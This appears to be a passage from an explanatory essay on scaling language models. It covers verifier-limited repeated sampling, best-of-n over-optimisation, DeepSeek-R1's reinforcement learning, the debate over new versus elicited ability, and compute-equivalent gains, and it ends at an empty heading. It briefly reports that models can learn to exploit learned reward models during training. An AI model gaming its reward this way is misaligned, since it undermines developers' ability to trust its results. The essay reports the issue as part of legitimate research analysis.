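### Automatic checks and the ceiling they set

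In some fields, ordinary software can check an answer. A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a system can keep sampling until a proof passes. Programmers can run unit tests, which compare a program's behaviour with what it should do.

When answers can be checked automatically, higher coverage directly means more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. However, a bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer with a new bug may have no test that can tell a real fix from a false one.

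Some of the benchmarks' tests had faults. The tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, 122 problems came with known correct Python solutions, and the tests for 35 of those problems rejected at least one correct solution.

A test that accepts wrong answers does more damage than one that rejects correct answers, which wastes samples. Stroebl and colleagues showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that accepting wrong answers limits the accuracy of resampling. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and a test accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 correct ones and 99 wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are correct, however many the model generates.

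Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. After N attempts,

chance of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the ceiling is a/s. In the example, a is 1% and s is 1.99%, which gives a ceiling of about 50%.

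| Attempts | At least one is correct | System submits a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

With ten attempts, the imperfect verifier performs almost as well as a perfect one. A researcher who tests only small numbers of attempts might therefore miss the ceiling on performance.

Harder problems have lower ceilings. With the same verifier, the ceiling is 99% if the model gets a problem right half the time, but about 9% if it is right once in a thousand attempts. To reach 99% on the problem in the table, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one in 10,000 wrong answers. As developers use repeated sampling to reach harder problems, they will need stricter verifiers.

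Stronger models can also make checking harder. Stroebl and colleagues found that the tests passed a larger share of the wrong programs from models with higher single-attempt accuracy. Iyengar confirmed this across 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using more thorough tests to identify the correct programs. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only in unusual cases. A stronger model also gives correct answers more often, so the ceiling could rise or fall.

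At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models that Iyengar tested showed the same effect, passing more wrong answers from the stronger of two models. The effect disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that both models' correct answers passed equally often, which can't be done with a pass-or-fail test because it has no threshold.

### When a high score stops meaning a good answer

Always submitting the highest-scoring answer can also fail because a learned score only approximates quality. With enough samples, the system may choose an answer that scores highest because the verifier overrates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem, which they called over-optimisation, in 2022.

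If we rank every answer a model might give by score, each answer has a position u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-n selects a sampled answer if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n − 1). Any of the n attempts could produce the selected answer, so best-of-n makes that answer n × u^(n − 1) times as likely as it would be in a single attempt.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) × log u. Among winning answers log u averages −1/n, which gives

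divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

If some answers can tie, the divergence is smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound. With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.4 for ten samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. The distribution moves slowly, since each further tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 to the bound.

Choosing the best of n samples can raise the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of n. An answer that the model gives once in a million attempts has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen from 1,000 samples, however highly the verifier rates it. Whether the change in probabilities is an improvement depends on which answers the verifier scores highly.

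In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse the choice as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the average scores matter most, and a verifier that usually prefers correct answers helps. With many samples, the extremes of the two distributions matter more. If wrong answers have a lower average score but vary more, the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the highest-scoring correct one, so accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero as the number of samples grows.

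When the scores follow bell curves, the overtaking happens at roughly

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where μc and μw are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are their standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. If the averages are 1 apart, the best wrong answer catches up at about 7 samples. If they are 2 apart, it catches up at about 3,000. A modest improvement in the verifier can therefore greatly extend the range over which sampling helps.

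Yano and colleagues tested whether real scores behave like this by running six reward models on samples from Brown's team, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, which over-optimisation requires. In some cases accuracy rose and then fell.

Yano and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping early. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stops if it estimates that the crossover has passed. They tested it with the reward model that over-optimised most often. The rule improved accuracy and saved computation where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, but gave no benefit where more samples would have kept helping. It needs no answer key, but it assumes that correct answers score higher on average, so it can't correct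 for a verifier that scores wrong answers higher.

### Repeated mistakes and divided budgets

Asking several judges improves a verifier only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%.

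The ceiling falls whenever the acceptance rate for wrong answers grows by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones, which happened on 61% of the problems. Overall accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when choosing among 64 samples.

Using a second model to write some of the answers has a similar weakness, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, each solved the same 38 of the 128 MATH problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing their answers added 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent.

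Judging each answer also uses computation that could have gone to another attempt, as does using a larger model. Brown and colleagues compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 at equal computation. The smaller model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a trial run to decide how to divide the budget. From a few dozen labelled answers to each of a set of sample problems, it estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier is wrong and how much its mistakes overlap. It then predicts the success rate for each possible division. On problems outside the trial, the best version of the method for each test came within 0.8 points of the division that turned out to be best. Each of the fixed rules that Iyengar compared fell at least 2.5 points short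 on at least one test.

Always using the strongest model was nearly optimal with large budgets but lost about 12 points on MATH on average, because the smallest budgets didn't allow even one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model. Three attempts by the small model would have solved 36% of the problems. Strict checking could also reduce the number of problems solved. When a software agent made only one attempt at each bug, discarding the patches that a verifier rated below 0.5 lowered the share it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and the agent had no others to use instead.

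These results come from stored samples, many from models released in 2024, and some tests used a simulated verifier. The percentages may not apply to newer systems. SPLIT also needs an answer key for its trial problems, so it is most useful to someone who has many similar tasks and can reliably mark a few of them.

### Estimating the gain in advance

Scoring answers can take longer than generating them. In Zhang and Li's experiments, a reward model took about 30 minutes on one graphics chip to score a set of answers that had taken 6 to 12 minutes to generate. They therefore looked for a way to predict the benefit of best-of-n before scoring any answers.

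Researchers fine-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters in different ways, sampled 64 answers to each of 200 questions, and fitted a simple linear formula to four features of the answers. Two features measure how widely the answers differ, a third measures how much their lengths vary, and the fourth, which requires an answer key, records how early the first correct answer appears.

The formula ranked 56 combinations of model and task by their gain with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Most of this accuracy seems to come from the average spread of a model's answers. If a model gives the same answer every time, a verifier has nothing to choose between. On 50 of the combinations, spread alone predicted the gain about as well (0.889) as the four features did together (0.890).

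In an earlier test with 18 features and 32 combinations, the five with the highest predicted gains improved by 18 points on average, compared with 9 points for five chosen at random. But this version of the formula failed to predict gains from majority voting. When Zhang and Li fitted it to mathematics and tried it on programming, the correlation was −0.56, so it tended to rank the combinations in the wrong order. They had measured agreement between programs by comparing function names and argument lists, but programs that match on both can still behave differently. Good results on mathematics are therefore a poor basis for forecasting how much a model will gain from sampling in another field.

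### Tasks without a cheap check

Much human work has no answer key, proof checker or short answer to vote on. Giannone and colleagues tried to choose among samples using only the model's uncertainty, which they measured by entropy. Entropy describes how spread out the probabilities for the next token are, and it is low when one token has most of the probability. Their method takes the median entropy over the last part of each answer, where the conclusion usually is, and chooses the answer with the lowest median.

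Across seven sets of questions in mathematics, science and programming, choosing answers by entropy performed about as well as majority voting. Voting had the higher average, 46.0%, while the entropy method had the higher median. The entropy method can also handle answers that software can't check for a match. In a test where a model turned images into engineering designs, it improved the result by 20% over a single attempt.

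A model with low entropy is confident but can still be wrong. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among samples does not help when nearly all of them share the same mistaken assumption. For such cases, they give a guiding copy of the model extra information, such as an expert's marking criteria, and use that copy to steer the first steps of the answer. This improved complex medical responses by up to 26.5%, but someone who understood the task had to write the criteria first.

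## Reasoning learned by reinforcement: old ability drawn out or new ability made

Developers can use a verifier during training as well as after it. The model attempts problems, the verifier checks its final answers, and the developers adjust the model's parameters to make correct answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the approach famous, and DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own version, R1, in January 2025.

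Forecasters need to know what reinforcement learning adds to a model. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, can solve many problems if it makes enough attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes those rare successes common, its gains will run out once the trained model solves in one attempt what the base model could solve in many. Further progress would then require better pre-training. If reinforcement learning creates new ability, the gains could continue as long as developers can supply problems, verifiers and compute.

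### How the training works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. They first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, giving its working before each final answer.
2. A program checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, as did answers laid out in the required format.
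3. The training software compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable, while limiting how far the model could move at once.

The comparison in part 3 produces a number called the advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the adjustment:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

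The table shows the advantages when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, leaving out the reward for format.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when the model rarely gets the question right, but a question that the model always fails has no effect. All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so unnecessary steps in a correct solution become more probable along with the steps that mattered. Over many answers, the steps that appear more often in correct solutions increase most in probability.

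DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a vote among several answers. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. When the team doubled the maximum answer length after step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped.

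R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the team added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only slightly above R1-Zero. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, it scored 87.6% against R1-Zero's 24.7%. On the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond, it scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

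The method depends on a fast, reliable way to check answers. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model can learn to exploit them during training. They did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where checking was slow, and R1 improved little there over DeepSeek's earlier model. For tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable check, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

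### Evidence that training draws out existing ability

Guo and colleagues credit the base model with much of R1's potential. The base model's pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with their trained versions at different numbers of attempts. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens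 or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

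Yue and colleagues saw this happen during one training run, in which accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 attempts steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. They also calculated how probable a trained model's answers to two AIME problems were under the base model, and found that they were among the answers the base model was most likely to write.

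If there is a ceiling, these models were still far below it. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's coverage at 256 attempts. Better training could therefore produce large gains without creating any new ability.

### Why hard problems teach so little

The advantage formula helps explain why coverage fails to grow. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when all the attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems beyond its reach. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will contain a correct answer only 1.6% of the time. DeepSeek went through its training questions about 1.6 times, so for most problems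 this hard, its model would have had no correct answer to learn from.

Cai and colleagues tried supplying the missing successes. They gave five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 256 attempts at each problem to find problems at or just beyond the edge of each model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average coverage at 256 attempts by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models.

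The result shows that the range of problems a model can solve can grow after pre-training, but the new solutions came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues similarly found that training a model to imitate a stronger one raised its coverage at every number of attempts. A frontier laboratory may have no stronger model to copy, although it could pay human experts or run its own model with more inference compute.

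### Replies from longer and broader training

People who think reinforcement learning creates new ability argue that the early experiments were too short or too narrow. Their best-known example is ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that this run took 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour) and produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

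Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found support for both sides. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured coverage at up to 1,024 attempts. Most often, training raised the single-attempt score and lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task where the Qwen base model rarely succeeded, training raised its single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%. The choice of training problems also mattered, since adding 5,000 programming problems reversed the direction in which Qwen's coverage moved on the CodeContests programming benchmark.

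Wider coverage doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy. Cheng and colleagues modelled training as a change in how often a model picks each strategy from a fixed set, and proved that this alone can widen or narrow coverage. Coverage at N attempts depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in N tries. The model can solve more of these problems within N attempts if training makes a rare but useful strategy more common, and fewer if training suppresses it.

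They also looked at the strategies directly, in 16 answers by each version of Qwen to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

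Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy was new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses in 1% of its answers would be missing from a set of 16 about 85% of the time.

### What counting successes can and cannot show

If a base model solves a problem by valid reasoning within a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning did not create the ability to solve it. A failure is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning did create the ability, because the base model might have succeeded with more attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so any line between problems a model can and cannot solve depends on the number of attempts chosen.

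Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. This suggests that guessing doesn't explain all the correct answers, but the sample is very small. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison between base and trained models.

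The distinction between old and new ability also becomes less useful for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten independent stages, and a base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90% per stage, it will complete the task 35% of the time. Training would have added no new skill at any stage, but in practice the model could now do something it couldn't do before. Tests on short competition problems don't measure most of this effect, which matters a great deal for forecasts about long jobs.

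Little public evidence exists from the largest training runs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's single-attempt success and its coverage at 16 attempts both rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training set. Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing diversity. But the coverage figures come from training problems, and 16 attempts is below the range where Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones. Measuring coverage at several hundred attempts would be much more informative.

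### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues studied how performance changes as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Over more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they found that the success rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling on that rate. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's preferred recipe, ScaleRL.

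| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of possible gain if B = 1 | Share of possible gain if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000. This makes reinforcement learning more predictable, but the curve implies that gains from a given model, recipe and set of problems will level off.

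Developers can raise the ceiling by changing those conditions. In one early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, although it slowed progress at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The effect of model size fits the view that pre-training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. But the recipe also changes the ceiling, so a plateau in one run isn't enough to locate that limit.

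The curve is also less reliable outside the subject of the training. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to their first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost identical at first. Later, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

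### Ord's exchange rate

Ord argues that most of the gain in early reasoning models came from longer chains of thought (about thirty times as long in one example), and less from better reasoning at a given length. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he estimates how much compute each kind of gain needs.

Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME against reinforcement learning compute and against inference compute. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but Ord judges that each covers a hundredfold range on a logarithmic scale. Across that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute.

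To compare both with pre-training, Ord uses estimates that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Pre-training compute also grew roughly a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

| Improvement | Increase in inference compute | Increase in reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| From about 20% to 80% on AIME | 100× | 10,000× |
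| A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | about 3× | 10× |
| One GPT generation | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Later OpenAI results roughly fit the pattern. Training o3 took about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as training o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. Across the two models, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%.

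Developers could make these increases because they started with so little reinforcement learning compute. The next table sets pre-training compute to 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 |

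The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 9% to total training compute and saves users from generating three times as many tokens. The last one brings a similar improvement but multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought that the leading laboratories were close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He concluded that they would soon be unable to keep scaling up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total compute, that longer reasoning would have to supply more of the future gains, and that this should push back forecasts of human-level AI.

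The evidence for the exchange rate is thin. Ord read the slopes mainly from one company's charts of one mathematics competition, and he got his figure for a GPT generation by multiplying several rough estimates. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the millionfold figure would fall to about 32,000. Results from Khatri and colleagues also suggest that the rate varies, since a better recipe or a larger base model produces larger gains from the same training.

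Any division of the gains between training and longer reasoning is also partly arbitrary, because the extra length helps little without the training. Training can also shorten the reasoning a model needs. When Meta penalised Muse Spark for long answers, the model at first improved by writing more, then began solving problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to reach higher scores.

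Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a more favourable estimate. It says that with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and that developers could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. On Ord's figures, tripling reinforcement learning compute is only as useful as increasing pre-training compute about 1.4-fold. Part of the gap is probably because Ord counts the benefit of longer answers separately. Epoch AI is also describing the earliest and easiest gains, and it warns that its tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

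### Why the early pace could not last

In both analyses, reinforcement learning started with very little compute. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold in a year. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months. Another tenfold increase would then require almost as large an increase in total training compute, which was growing only about fivefold a year for the largest training runs. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that the pace could not continue for much more than a year.

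Developers rarely publish how they divide their training compute, so outsiders can't measure directly how much the pace slowed in 2026. Spending on this training continued. In August, Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and used more varied training environments (quoted in Willison 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). According to SemiAnalysis' *the future of meta superintelligence*, three suppliers of human data and reinforcement learning environments each had annual recurring revenue of at least $1 billion, and several firms barely a year old had around $100 million.

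These reports are evidence that the compute used for reinforcement learning grew, but not that it grew a thousandfold. If reinforcement learning had used only a tenth as much compute as pre-training in September 2025, another year at the early thousandfold pace would have multiplied the total compute needed for a training run by about 90. A trend fitted to the first reasoning models therefore includes a period when reinforcement learning compute was rapidly catching up, which developers can't repeat, even if better training methods and larger base models continue to bring gains.

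## Measuring the gains in units of training compute

In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues set out four steps for calculating an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
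4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 is the hard one because it usually concerns a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they searched published papers for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. In one case, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat the 540-billion-parameter version on GSM8K when only the smaller model wrote out its steps. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the larger model took about 9 times as much compute. The gain from writing out the steps must therefore be more than 9, but the comparison doesn't show how much more. Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds of this kind.

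### The survey of 2023

The table gives some of the survey's estimates, with the one-time compute cost as a share of the original training run.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | about 10× |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Training the verifier on steps instead of final answers | a further 8 on mathematics | 0.001% | no change |
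| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | no change |
| AlphaCode's selection methods | about 6 on programming | 0.45% | under 2× |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time compute they required was usually less than 1% of that used in the original training. This figure excludes human work, such as the 800,000 labels for the step-by-step verifier, which would take over a thousand hours at five seconds each.

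AlphaCode, a DeepMind system, writes thousands of programs for each problem and submits ten. Most of the six enhancements behind its figure in the survey changed how the model was fine-tuned, although the survey describes them as ways of choosing which programs to submit. With 1,000 candidates per problem, the fine-tuning changes raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.4%. Adding the selection method, which groups programs by their behaviour and submits one from each large group, produced no further gain, with 12.2% solved.

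Davidson and colleagues also warn that papers tend to report the tests on which a new method looks best. The baseline can also make a method look better than it is. Google had trained its largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so extra training compute looked less useful than it could have been. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for chain of thought with a newer family of models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven sets of questions. An eighth set gave no meaningful estimate because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Most of these questions were less mathematical than the earlier ones, which probably explains part of the drop.

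### Why ten points can be worth 3 times the compute or 100

When no suitable pair of models exists, Davidson and colleagues sometimes fit a line to scores at different amounts of training compute and extend it. Suppose the score rises by s points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and an enhancement adds g points. Then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

The table shows what an enhancement that adds ten points is worth on different tests.

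| Points gained from ten times the training compute | Value of a ten-point enhancement |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 3× |
| 10 | 10× |
| 5 | 100× |
| 2.5 | 10,000× |

The enhancement helps equally in every row, and only the benefit of training changes. A very large factor can therefore mean that more training barely helps on the test. When s is small, a slight error in measuring it also changes the factor greatly.

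The PaLM results show how much the estimate depends on the method. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters raised the answer-only score on GSM8K by 8.3 points, or about 8.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. Writing out the steps raised the smaller model's score by 20.3 points, which at that rate is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(20.3/8.8), or about 200. The same results therefore support both "over 9" and "about 200", but the second figure assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate far beyond the largest model Google tested.

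Some of the survey's highest values come from extending a line in this way. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gains on four tests, with and without a majority vote among several answers:

| | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
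| Further training and voting | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 12 |

On these figures, voting multiplied the gain by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8K. A factor of 1.2 million requires only that the enhancements add about six times as many points as a tenfold increase in training compute, which is easy when training adds few points. The 700 is therefore not good evidence that a majority vote is worth 700 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the scores don't grow in a straight line. Their summary table gives the MATH and OCWCourses results as "over 2,000".

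InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, has a figure of over 3,900, which Davidson and colleagues calculated by multiplying a gain of 30 from imitating human examples by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning on human preferences. The figure is so high because the test asked people which answers they preferred, which is what the reinforcement learning had optimised. InstructGPT gained nothing on many standard language tests.

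### Why the factors do not simply multiply

Multiplying two factors is correct if both enhancements improve the same test, their point gains add up in full, and the score rises with training at a constant rate. Gains measured on different tests don't meet the first condition. If one technique adds ten points on a test where s is 5 and another adds ten points on a test where s is 20, their factors are 100 and about 3. The product, about 300, doesn't describe performance on either test.

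Even on a single test, two techniques may fix the same mistakes. Suppose s is 10, meaning that a tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points. If each technique adds ten points alone but the two together add only twelve, the product of their factors is 100, while the real gain is equivalent to about 16 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that most combinations have diminishing returns like this, but they found too few studies of combined enhancements to measure the effect.

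This gap makes future enhancements hard to forecast. Eli and Joel, working with the AI risk assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend the survey into a trend over time. They wanted to estimate how much more dangerous a model might become as others kept enhancing it after it was released or stolen. They call their estimated rates "very rough" and conclude that the data are insufficient. Their priorities for new experiments include measuring how well enhancements combine, and testing dangerous abilities directly instead of inferring them from average compute-equivalent gains.

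METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, collected some direct evidence on combinations. An agent is a model running inside a program that lets it take actions, see the results and decide what to do next. METR gave a series of agents 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering questions using the web, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
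|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pre-training only, simple scaffolding | 5% |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, simple scaffolding | 30% |
| The same model with METR's best scaffolding | 38% |

METR's best agent had better prompts and more tools. At every step it also generated eight possible actions and took the one scored highest by a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings. Together these changes added eight points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about 26 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

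These results allow a rough conversion into training compute. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, although OpenAI hasn't published either figure. If the difference between the two models is worth a factor of ten, OpenAI's post-training was also worth about ten, and METR's additions were worth 10^(8/26), or about two. METR's several enhancements, added to a model that OpenAI had already trained well, therefore produced a smaller total gain than a single enhancement typically did in the survey.

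METR says its estimate of the gain from post-training may be too high, because its staff spent only a day or two writing prompts for the pre-trained model. Its estimate of the gain from scaffolding may be too low, because staff could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out many obvious techniques. Scaffolding can also lower performance, since two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

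METR expected that substantial improvements were still possible. Six months later, OpenAI announced o1.

### The gain from reasoning training

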